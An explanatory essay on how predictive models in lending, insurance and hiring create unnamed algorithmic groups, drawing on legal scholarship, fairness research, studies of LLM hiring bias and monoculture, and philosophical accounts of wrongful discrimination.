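# Protecting computationally defined groups that no one has named in advance

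## How models sort people into groups that have no name

An algorithmic group is a set of people whom a predictive model treats alike, or makes similar errors about, because of correlated data about them. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, crash a car or do well in a job. People with the same estimate may be linked mainly by traits that few people would recognise as an identity, such as owning a type of phone, being active at a certain hour of the night or having recently changed address. They form an unnamed group if no law, institution or community had identified them as a group before someone built the model.

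Anti-discrimination law mostly restricts unequal treatment based on a list of protected attributes, such as sex, ethnicity and age, and people who complain of discrimination normally have to connect their complaint to one of these. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Sandra Wachter (2022) argues that groups created by algorithms rarely have such a connection and so fall outside the law, although decisions about them can deny people loans and jobs. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) addressed a related problem in computer science. Their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires a model's scores to be accurate, within a small tolerance, in every group that a large family of simple rules can pick out, whether or not anyone has thought of the group. How far multicalibration addresses the legal problem depends on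 how the groups form and how the people in them are harmed.

### From features to a decision

A predictor is a function that takes facts about a person, called features (income, past payments, type of device, time of application), and returns a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability of some outcome. To obtain the function, a programmer runs a learning algorithm that searches for correlations in the records of past customers whose outcomes the company already knows. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a bank's predictor that gives a person with four particular characteristics a 5% chance of not paying back, though those characteristics need not cause the failure to pay.

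A lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and refusing everyone on the wrong side of it. A German online furniture shop did this in 2015 and 2016. It shipped goods before customers paid, so each order was in effect a short loan, and it screened out customers whose predicted risk of default exceeded 10%. The prediction drew on a credit bureau's score and on ten traces that people leave by visiting a website, including the device, the operating system, the email provider, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped an email address. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed about 270,000 of the shop's orders and found that the ten traces alone separated defaulters from payers slightly better than the bureau's score did. Given one random defaulter and one random payer, a model using only the traces ranked the two correctly 69.6% of the time,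 compared with 68.3% for the bureau's score and 50% for guessing.

Their regression, which may differ from the shop's own formula, also shows how features combine. Each feature has a weight that multiplies the odds of default. For a typing error in the email address, the weight is about 5.25. If a customer's other data imply a 2% risk, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 5.25 gives odds of 0.107, which is a risk of 9.7%. Under a 10% rule, this customer still gets the furniture on credit. A customer who also places the order after midnight, which raises the odds further, is refused. No single fact about the customer explains the refusal, and everyone else with a similar mix of facts is refused too.

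### Three ways a group comes about

Companies build some groups on purpose. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the US consumer-protection agency, studied firms that sell pricing and targeting tools and described software that divides shoppers into segments by what they have bought, where they are and how they behave on a page. The signals can be as detailed as how far down someone scrolls or whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse. In a separate enforcement action, the FTC alleged that InMarket, a data broker, used location data to sort people into audiences such as "parents of preschoolers" and "wealthy and not healthy", which it provided to advertisers. People in these audiences may never learn that a company has labelled them.

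A lender that only applies a threshold needs no labels, but its rule still produces groups, because the same combination of features puts many people on the same side of the line. In the furniture shop's data, where the average default rate was 0.94%, Android users defaulted at 1.79% and customers with a Yahoo address at 1.96%. Customers with both defaulted at 4.30%, a higher rate than the riskiest tenth by credit score. Mac users with an address from T-Online, a relatively expensive German provider, defaulted at 0.36%. Customers who use both Android and Yahoo are not a community, and those two features alone would not take anyone past a 10% cut-off. Combined with a few more features they could, and nobody at the shop would have had to think about who was in the resulting group. There are also too many possible groups to list by hand. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 exact combinations,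 and if a rule may also ignore some of the features, there are 59,049 possible descriptions.

People can also form a group because a model is wrong about all of them in the same way. Machine-learning researchers use the term "error slice" for a subset of cases on which a model errs systematically, even if its accuracy over the whole population looks good. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of a classifier that does poorly at spotting toxic comments about one particular demographic. Their experiments looked for slices that people had already defined, so they test the search method but don't show how many unsuspected slices exist. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a more recent method for image classifiers, recovered known problem groups in experiments and also found previously unknown failure modes. Credit files are very different from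 images and online comments, but there too an error slice exists as soon as the model makes the errors, and it may remain unnamed until someone looks for it.

### Dog owners, mouse movements and proxies

Wachter classifies algorithmic groups differently, by whether a human can understand what defines them. Some groups are comprehensible but lack legal protection, such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers and sad teenagers. If a model linked video games to low earnings, gamers could lose out on loans and insurance without any legal protection as a group. Other groups are incomprehensible, either because their defining features may mean nothing to an observer, as with pixels, web traffic or mouse movements, or because the features are clear but the boundary is obscure. Wachter's example of an obscure boundary is a program that clusters people by how often they use particular words in social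 media posts. The words are understandable, but no one could say why the line between two clusters runs where it does.

Many of these groups are also short-lived, and their members often do not know that they belong to them. The interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022) discusses a job applicant who loses out one day because of their web browser and the next because of their shopping habits. Wachter uses the term "artificial immutability" for group membership that people cannot see, understand or change because of how the system works. She is concerned about decisions that affect someone's chances in life and does not object to grouping itself, since employers need to select for skills and advertisers may want to reach dog owners who speak Spanish.

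Both of Wachter's categories exclude proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected attribute because they correlate with it. The standard American example is the ZIP code. Where housing is segregated, a lender that never asks about race but marks down certain ZIP codes can end up refusing many of the same people as a lender that discriminates by race. Wachter sets these cases aside because the law can already address them, at least in principle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several rival accounts of what makes a trait a proxy. If a strong correlation is enough, ZIP code can qualify. If the trait must predict the outcome only because it correlates with race, ZIP code does not qualify, since it also carries information about wealth. Whether a given set of people is an algorithmic group in Wachter's sense or a protected group identified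 by proxy can therefore depend on which account one accepts.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius built a hypothetical case to remove that ambiguity. An electricity company looks at customers who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. It finds that 5% of them disappeared over the past five years, leaving unpaid bills that averaged 1,000 euros. The company now asks everyone who fits the description for a deposit of 1,000 euros, and asks their neighbours for 100. In one version, 90% of the people who fit the description have dark skin, and the deposit is a familiar case of indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule falls mainly on one ethnic group. In the other version, the group matches the national average on every protected ground, such as ethnicity and gender, so fitting the description reveals nothing about any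 of them.

The two authors call the second version far-fetched. It is also impossible as written, because a rule that selects people born within a seven-year span cannot yield a group with the national spread of ages, but replacing the birth years with another feature repairs the example. The two authors think the practice could still be unfair, for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or sex. If most people in the group are poor, the larger deposit falls mainly on the poor. The criteria also seem irrelevant to the people who have to meet them. And 95% of the group will never leave a debt, yet each person must put down 1,000 euros when the average expected loss is 50. The authors do not claim that every such practice is unfair, and they warn that the two versions are hard to separate in real life, since poverty and skin colour often go together.

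### Two documented cases

Real examples are less tidy and often harder to see into. One of the clearest comes from a lawsuit. CompuCredit, a company in Atlanta, marketed credit cards to Americans with poor credit records, including a Visa card with a limit of "up to" $3,250. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the company ran an undisclosed "behavioral" scoring model that cut the credit limits of people who used the card in certain ways. Taking out cash was one, although the company had advertised cash withdrawals as a benefit of the card. Paying certain kinds of business was another:

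- direct marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors and personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars, night clubs and pool halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

The agency alleged that CompuCredit sometimes reduced a customer's credit limit to less than the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it. Someone who had paid for marriage counselling and someone who had bought a retreaded tyre belonged to the same group, and neither could have known it. Each item on the list is easy to understand, so the group is comprehensible in Wachter's sense. The agency objected to the secrecy. Its count on the scoring model alleges a deceptive failure to disclose the model and does not address whether a lender may penalise people for seeing a counsellor. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting a violation, and the FTC (2008) valued the redress at more than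 $114 million in credits to customers' accounts. That sum came from reversing fees across the company's card programmes, so it does not measure what the scoring cost customers.

In the other case, some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance to customers whose house number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the insurers had found a correlation between these house numbers and accidents in their past data. The customers had presumably never thought of themselves as a group, and an insurer can profit from such a pattern without knowing the reason for it.

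### A lender with 10,000 applicants

A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a score of v, a fraction v have the predicted outcome. When a calibrated model gives 1,000 borrowers a score of 0.60, about 600 of them repay. A false refusal occurs when a lender turns down someone who would have repaid. A calibrated model can still lead to many false refusals, as an invented example shows.

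A lender has 10,000 applicants and approves those whom its model scores at 0.70 or more. Group G is the 400 applicants who apply at night, on old phones, after a recent move. The model gives each of them a score of 0.60, so the lender refuses them all. The example assumes that 240 of them would repay, which an actual lender could not observe because they never receive a loan. Since 240 is 60% of 400, the score is calibrated on G.

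G contains a subgroup, H, of 160 people with long records of paid utility bills. They are much better risks than the score implies.

| | People | Score | Repayers the score implies | Actual repayers | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 160 | 0.60 | 96 | 136 | 85% |
| Rest of G | 240 | 0.60 | 144 | 104 | 43.3% |
| All of G | 400 | 0.60 | 240 | 240 | 60% |

The score undercounts the repayers in H by 40 and overcounts those in the rest of G by 40. These errors cancel, so anyone who checks only G as a whole will miss them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out this weakness in calibration: a lender can pass the test by giving every member of a group the group's average score, and still hurt the members who are well qualified. This can happen without any intent to harm. A company that wants the best return may work on telling good risks from bad where it expects more profitable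 customers, and give everyone else the same low score.

G and H are both unnamed groups, but they arise differently. Everyone in G is refused because they share a combination of features. What the members of H have in common is the model's error about them. It puts their chance of repaying at 60% when it is 85%, and a score that reflected their record would clear the threshold. Of the remaining 240 people in G, 104 would also repay. A more accurate group score would hurt these 240, because it would fall from 0.60 to about 0.43.

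## How a chance pattern becomes lasting disadvantage

When a lender wrongly refuses a member of H, that person loses one loan. The damage grows if the lender never discovers its error, or if other lenders make the same one. Unequal treatment can also start from luck alone, when a decision-maker gets a good result from one group early on and stops trying the others.

### Early luck and too little exploration

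Anyone who chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality faces a trade-off. Repeating the choice that has worked so far (exploitation) will probably work again, while trying something else (exploration) may fail but gives new information. Suppose an employer hires one person from each of two groups for the same kind of job, and members of both groups succeed 90% of the time. The first hire does well and the second happens to fail. If the employer then hires only from the first group, it builds up a long record for that group, while its record for the second remains a single failure. An employer tends to correct a mistaken good impression of a group because it keeps hiring from that group and sees the failures, but a mistaken bad impression can last indefinitely because the employer stops hiring from the group and learns nothing more about it.

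*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, fall into this pattern. The researchers adapted a game that psychologists had designed for people. The model plays a consultant who helps a mayor fill jobs in a fictional city, whose residents belong to four invented groups: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model is given one vacancy and one applicant from each group, recommends an applicant, and is immediately told whether that person suited the job. The jobs are divided into four classes by how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors are high in both and janitors low in both, while lawyers and childcare aides are each high in one. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told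 this. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt.

Since the odds are equal, a player who recommends a Tufa for every doctor's post can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds, the same as a player who picks at random. Sorting the groups into different jobs does not change the expected score, so the results never give the player a reason to stop.

To measure the sorting, the researchers used a stratification index. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If a group's hires fall into the four job classes in shares p₁ to p₄, then

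entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

The entropy is 2 when the hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The index is the shortfall from 2, averaged over the groups and then over the runs:

stratification index = average over runs of (2 − average entropy of the groups)

With 40 rounds and four groups, each group gets ten hires on average. The splits in this table illustrate what different values of the index mean.

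| One group's ten hires across the four job classes | Index for that split | Nearby result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 | Random assignment: 0.25 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 | Human players: 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 | Frontier models, on average: 1.39 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | OpenAI's o3: 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because it rarely spreads ten hires evenly. People sorted the groups far more than chance would, and the frontier models (the most advanced model tested from each family) sorted them more than people did.

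The January 2026 version of the paper gives results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, three generations of Gemini Flash (1.5, 2.0 and 2.5), two sizes of Qwen 2.5, several Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. All date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. Within each family, the newer and larger models sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without writing out their reasoning. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. A weak model that chooses more or less at random keeps exploring by accident.

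An invented group that became doctors in one run often got a different job in another, which suggests that the pattern did not come from associations the models already had. If "Tufa" reminded them of a pleasant word, for instance, that group should end up in the same jobs every time. Wu and colleagues compared each group's jobs between pairs of runs, using a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, the scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models still sorted people heavily, but mostly along lines learned in training.

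The researchers also pooled 400 opening choices per model, made before any feedback, and found indices between 0.03 and 0.23. They took this as evidence against prior associations because every index was below the random baseline of 0.25. But that baseline comes from games with only 40 choices. With 400 choices spread over the groups, chance would produce an index of only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 answering without written reasoning had the highest index (0.23), the lowest difference between runs (0.30) and one of the highest levels of sorting (1.79), so some of its pattern probably did come from training. The case for early luck is stronger for the other models.

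### What reduced the sorting

Raising a model's "temperature" setting, which makes its output more random, had little effect. Of the four models tested this way, only Qwen 2.5 72B improved by a statistically significant amount, and its index of 0.91 was still above the human level. Asking models to write out their reasoning helped slightly. Lowering every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% helped more, since a player whose first choice fails has a reason to try someone else, but the effect varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick had an index of 1.23 without written reasoning and 0.31 with it.

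Appeals to fairness in the prompt worked only partly, but a bonus for variety worked much better. The researchers offered the model an extra 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n is the number of people it had already hired from the same group for that class of job. The first hire from a group earns one extra point, the second half a point, and the third a third of a point. With the bonus, almost every model and prompt scored below the random baseline, though Gemini continued to sort. When groups really do have different strengths, the bonus rewards some worse matches. It also requires counting hires by group, so whoever sets it must already have a list of groups. Nobody could have set such a bonus for the lender's group G, because nobody knew that G existed.

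The experiment has the same limitation, because its prompts named all four groups in every round, which made group membership the obvious thing to generalise from. A further test, in which models placed refugees in Canadian cities, is closer to how a lender's model works because it gave more information about each person. Adding age and education lowered the index for ethnic groups by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models could link the feedback to these other features instead. The index measures sorting only by ethnic group, so part of the fall might be because the models had begun to sort people by age or education. With dozens of features available, a system might sort people by a combination that no one is measuring.

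More rounds did not help the models find real differences either. In another variant, each group succeeded 90% of the time in one class of job and less often, down to 75%, in the rest. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80. Guessing would give 25%.

### What a lender never learns about the people it refuses

In the hiring game, every group has an applicant in every round, so a neglected group can still get another chance, but a lender with a fixed threshold may never give it one. The lender in the example refuses everyone in G, including the 136 people in H who would have repaid. It has all 400 applications but doesn't know whether any of those applicants would have repaid.

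A year later, the lender updates its model with the latest repayment records. Those records cover only the people it approved, and none of them combined a night-time application with an old phone and a recent move. The learning algorithm has to score the next applicants of this kind using older data or approved borrowers who partly resemble them. Neither source necessarily shows that, in G, a long record of paid utility bills goes with an 85% chance of repaying. Among approved borrowers, most of whom have good credit files anyway, utility bills may add almost nothing to the prediction. The updated model then gives them little weight, H scores about 0.60 again, and the lender again refuses everyone in it.

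An error in the opposite direction would not last as long. Suppose the model had given the other 240 people in G a score of 0.75. The lender would have approved them and expected 60 defaults. It would have seen 136, and someone would have looked into it. Lenders therefore discover false approvals much more readily than false refusals. The usual performance figures do not correct this imbalance because they also come from approved borrowers, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on everyone who received a loan and still be badly wrong about H.

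Some refused applicants will borrow elsewhere, and the lender might be able to buy data on how those loans turned out. It would still have to look at H separately, because the errors cancel out over G as a whole. Approving a few applicants at random from below the threshold would produce some of the missing outcomes, but some of those applicants would default.

Refusal may also change the data available to later models. A member of H who cannot get a loan cannot build up a history of repaying one. If a future model rewards such a history, she will score worse for lacking it, and the lower score will seem to reflect her own credit risk rather than the earlier refusal.

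Hiring models can have a similar gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company pymetrics screened job applicants using online games. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to tell the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The random people served only as a contrast; they were not people who had tried the job and failed. A model built this way favours applicants who play like the existing staff, and it has no information about how rejected applicants would have performed. If a certain kind of player is rare among the staff because of past hiring habits, the model can continue those habits without anyone noticing.

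### The same refusal everywhere

If lenders judge applicants differently, a member of H refused by one may get a loan from another, which then learns that she repays. If they all use the same model, they all refuse her, and none learns that she would have repaid. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that systems with shared components give the same person more similar outcomes. Suppose that five lenders each have a 30% chance of refusing an applicant. All five refuse her about one time in 400 if their decisions are independent, but 30% of the time if they share a model and a threshold.

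Separate companies can also reach similar decisions without buying from the same supplier. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied ten LLMs from ten providers, including Nvidia, IBM, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. All had publicly available weights and between 14 and 35 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial systems. The researchers used data from online vacancies and career profiles to generate realistic job openings in 76 occupations, with two candidates for each opening. Each LLM had to choose which candidate to interview.

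The researchers then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race (Black or white), gender and age (under 35 or over 45), creating eight versions of the same person. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed in half the trials. With ten openings per occupation, each model made 121,600 decisions. A version counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose it in fewer than half of their trials.

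Ten models that decided by coin toss would exclude about 0.2% of candidates under this rule. The base models, which are trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6%. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, they excluded 17.3%. Exclusion rates across the eight demographic groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% after post-training. Age accounted for most of the gap. The post-trained models excluded an average of 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training had made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people.

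Much of the increase in exclusion has a more benign explanation. Bone and colleagues measured the models' agreement about demographic traits separately from their other agreement. With post-training, the average correlation between two models' demographic biases rose by 0.09, while the correlation between their other judgments rose by 0.38. The post-trained models' choices also depended more on how well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy. One of the two candidates has to be rejected, and good judges should agree on which one if one is clearly weaker. The differences between demographic groups are harder to defend, because the versions of a candidate differed only in name and graduation date.

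The researchers could measure those differences because they had chosen race, gender and age in advance. The 17.3% may include other groups that eight demographic averages would not reveal, such as people with an unusual sequence of jobs. The study also did not involve actual employers. All ten models judged the same pairs of candidates, whereas a real applicant competes against different people at each firm.

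*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that sharing an algorithm may not change how many people lose out. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people will be left without a job either way. Sharing can change who those ten are, and whether it is worse for the same people to lose repeatedly is a moral question. Credit differs because the number of loans is not fixed in the same way. If every lender overlooks H, there may be 136 fewer good loans, rather than the same number going to other people.

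### Applicants who failed everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues followed real people from one employer to another using pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The company's models scored the applications and, on average, did not recommend 41.8% of them. Employers typically rejected these applicants without further consideration.

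Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, those shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also calculated the rates expected by chance from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rates were again significantly higher. They then analysed an earlier field experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

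Some employers used the same model, but few applicants encountered the same model at two companies. Repeated rejection more often came from reused game results. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics used the results for every application in between. Different models therefore assessed the same session, and often weighed the results in similar ways. One bad session could hurt someone's applications to several employers for most of a year.

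The researchers had pymetrics run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its other models, which produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models, so none was excluded entirely. But applicants who stuck to the kinds of positions that people like them applied for would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

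An overall average can also hide unequal treatment. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That difference passes the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which investigators become concerned if one group's rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell short of the guideline for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Anyone can repeat this check for a group that appears on a form, but the people who failed everywhere have no such label. They share only poor results on the same set of games, which makes them closer to an unnamed group than the Tufa or workers over 45 are. It is unclear from their rejection rates whether they all played in a similar way or failed for many different reasons. Bommasani and colleagues also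 did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so some of these applicants may have been poor candidates and others may have been in H's position.

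## Does wrongful discrimination need a socially recognised group?

Many philosophers would say that the lender does not discriminate against the members of G, even if it treats them badly. They think discrimination concerns groups that matter in social life, such as women or Muslims, and people who apply for loans at night, on old phones and soon after moving are not such a group. Other philosophers think discrimination can be based on any trait. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "discrimination" and partly about what the people in G could reasonably complain of. Some of the complaints that philosophers have described do not depend on belonging to a recognised group.

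### The standard definition

In the broadest sense, to discriminate is to treat one person worse than another because of some trait. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a political philosopher at Aarhus University, proposed a narrower definition in 2013, which Holroyd (2017), in *The social psychology of discrimination*, takes as a starting point. For a lender that refuses one applicant and approves another, it comes to five conditions:

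1. The refused applicant has a property that the approved one lacks, or the lender believes so.
2. The lender treats the refused applicant worse.
3. It does so because of the property.
4. The property is membership of a socially salient group.
5. Acts of this type leave people with the property worse off, or would if they were common, or the lender acts out of dislike or a belief that such people are inferior.

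A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it shapes how people interact across many parts of social life. Race, religion and gender define such groups. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives toenail length as an example of a property that normally does not. An employer who hired people by toenail length would be acting bizarrely, and perhaps unfairly, but would not be discriminating in the sense that requires a socially salient group.

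G clearly meets the first two conditions. The third depends on what "because" means. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes two readings. If the decision-maker must have the trait in mind as a reason, the lender does not refuse anyone because of membership in G, since nobody there has thought about G. If the trait only has to explain the outcome, the condition holds, and a programmer could check it by changing the phone, move and application time in an applicant's data and running the model again. Someone would still have to decide whether to change the income that tends to go with a newer phone. The fifth condition could also hold if enough lenders refused the same people. On the second reading, then, only the fourth condition excludes G.

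H's case is different because the model does not use the record of paid utility bills that sets H apart, so the lender does not refuse anyone on the basis of that record. The lender refuses H and the rest of G alike, but it is wrong about H roughly twice as often. If H's members have a complaint, it is that the lender failed to treat them differently from the rest of G.

Defenders of the fourth condition argue that the most serious injustices in history have mostly followed group lines that everyone could see, and that we need a concept to pick out such injustices. They also point to the scale of the harm. In Lippert-Rasmussen's example, an employer's preference for green-eyed applicants may reflect just as bad a character as racism does, but it will rarely do much damage because other employers do not share it. Paul Woodruff compared discrimination to walking on grass, which ruins a lawn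 only when enough people do it.

Holroyd shows that the words "many parts of social life" can decide whether a case counts as discrimination. In some psychology experiments, researchers grouped participants by whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots in a picture. People then gave more of the available rewards to members of their own group, although the grouping meant nothing outside the laboratory. Holroyd suggests that we could count such cases as discrimination by tying salience to a particular setting, so that a group is salient there if perceived membership shapes how people interact there. The Tufa and Aima of the hiring game would pass this test, since every prompt named them. G might still fail it, because no person perceives who belongs to it and only a scoring function responds to membership.

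### Hair colour, syllables and genes

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thinks discrimination need not involve a socially salient group. His *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) defines discrimination as differential treatment that depends on ascribing a property of any kind to one person and not to another. He thinks an employer who hires by hair colour discriminates against the rejected applicants even in a society where hair colour has no social importance, and that a definition which excludes them is too narrow. He also warns against building moral judgements into the definition, where they may escape scrutiny. Nethanel Lipshitz, the guest on episode 129 of the philosophy podcast *Elucidations*, takes a similar view of a shopkeeper who throws out a customer because of the customer's hat.

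Critics reply that Eidelson's definition covers too much. A thief who robs one house instead of another because it has weaker locks has responded to a difference between two people, but calling the theft discrimination does not help explain why it is wrong.

In *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011), Frej Klem Thomsen examines the reasons for limiting the concept of discrimination to certain groups, and rejects them all. He asks why firing a woman for having three syllables in her first name should be any less serious, other things being equal, than firing her for being black or Muslim. Protecting people only for traits they cannot change, such as race and sex, would also cover those whose birth year has digits that add up to an even number. It would leave out religious converts, who have changed their religion once and could do so again. Selecting people by traits they did not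 choose is also not always wrong, since a baseball team may need a left-handed pitcher.

The better argument for requiring a salient group is that discrimination against such groups does extra harm, because the same people suffer it repeatedly and come to expect it. Thomsen accepts that this is usually true. But excluding other groups altogether would require showing that harm becomes a different kind of wrong above some threshold, and that only salient groups ever reach it. He finds no argument for such a threshold, and a dismissal for an eccentric reason could ruin a vulnerable person's life. Thomsen concludes that salience is a good practical reason to watch some groups more closely, but that it doesn't justify denying that anyone else can be a victim. He also acknowledges that Lippert-Rasmussen treats the restriction as a convention that reflects a tendency, so their positions are closer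 than they seem.

Genetic predisposition is a harder case than syllables, because the disadvantage is realistic. Suppose insurers turn down people who carry a gene variant that raises the risk of a disease in middle age. The carriers look like everyone else, may not know they have the variant, and share no social life, so by the usual test they are not a salient group. Yet many people would readily call the practice discrimination, and a 2008 US law bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information in this way. A defender of salience could say that the group would become salient once insurers, employers and banks all asked for the test result. That is probably right, but by then the carriers would already have lost a great deal. An alternative is to ask whether a group is systematically disadvantaged, even if no one recognises it as a group.

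### Harm, with and without accurate scores

Even if the refusal of G counts as discrimination, it may not be wrong. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) identifies three main accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He thinks that each explains some familiar cases of direct discrimination but that all three explain algorithmic cases less well, and he doubts that any single account will be enough.

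Suppose a second lender, unlike the first, has corrected its scores. It gives the 160 people in H a score of 0.85 and approves them all. It gives the other 240 people in G a score of about 0.43 and refuses them. If nothing in its data separates the 104 who would repay from the 136 who would not, this lender has made the best possible use of its information but still refuses 104 people who would have repaid.

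On a harm-based account, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. The first lender denies loans to 240 people who would have repaid, but some of them will find a cheaper loan elsewhere and may not be worse off overall. The 160 who would have defaulted may even be better off without the debt. Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson, who both defend the harm account, also give more weight to losses suffered by people who are already badly off. Judging the lender therefore requires knowing how poor the people in G are and whether anyone else will lend to them, and the score includes neither fact.

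Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, applies this approach to automated decisions. He argues that unequal accuracy between groups is not bad in itself, because a company could remove the inequality by making its decisions equally inaccurate for everyone. The first lender, which gets 60% of its decisions about G wrong, could raise its error rate for daytime applicants to 60% by refusing many more good borrowers, but this would help nobody in G. Thomsen thinks the harm to people is what is bad, and that it varies with how vulnerable they are.

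A lender with an accurate score can still cause this harm, as the second lender does to people who would have repaid. Accuracy affects how much of the harm a lender could avoid. By correcting the score for H, the first lender would make 136 more loans that are repaid and 24 more that default. Lending to the remaining 104 people who would repay would mean accepting another 136 defaults, and few people would say that the lender must do so.

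The standard objection to harm accounts is that some discrimination seems wrong without harming anyone. Suppose a man fires a woman because he dislikes women. He gives a convincing excuse, nobody ever learns his motive, and she soon finds a better-paid job. Many people think he has still wronged her, and the obvious explanation is his attitude.

### Disrespect

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander at first thought the disrespect consisted in a false belief that the victims have less moral worth than other people. A lender with no beliefs about G cannot show this kind of disrespect. On Eidelson's broader account, a decision-maker shows disrespect by failing to give someone's interests the weight they deserve, which requires neither hatred nor a belief that anyone is inferior.

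Whether the lender has done this depends on how the error came about. If its staff tested the model carefully and missed H, they made a mistake but did not disregard anyone. Suppose instead that they knew the scores were crude for people with old phones and left them crude because those customers were not worth the effort. That gives us a case for disrespect, though a business may put some limit on what it spends to assess each applicant. Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point about an employer who uses hiring criteria that are unfair to women because the criteria are convenient and he does not care about the effect. The lender's scores are identical in both cases, so the inaccuracy cannot itself be the wrong, though it may be evidence of one. A lender could also act disrespectfully on perfectly accurate scores.

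Some philosophers object that motives affect whether a person is to blame but not whether the act was permissible. T. M. Scanlon generally takes this view but makes an exception for discrimination. Without some such exception, a disrespect account could give us grounds to condemn the people who built the model but none to object to the refusals.

### Judging people by their group

A member of H might complain that the lender judged her by people like her and never considered her as an individual. In *Differences that make a difference*, a well-qualified young woman makes the same complaint to an employer who expects women to leave their jobs to raise children. But the work also describes such profiling as a universal feature of human thinking.

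Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that every judgement about an individual relies on generalisations, even the judgements that seem most personal. If treating someone as an individual meant never generalising, nobody could do it. A loan officer who has met an applicant and read ten years of her bank statements still has to assume that people who paid in the past usually pay in the future. The evidence in favour of H is of the same kind, and 24 of the 160 will default despite their good records.

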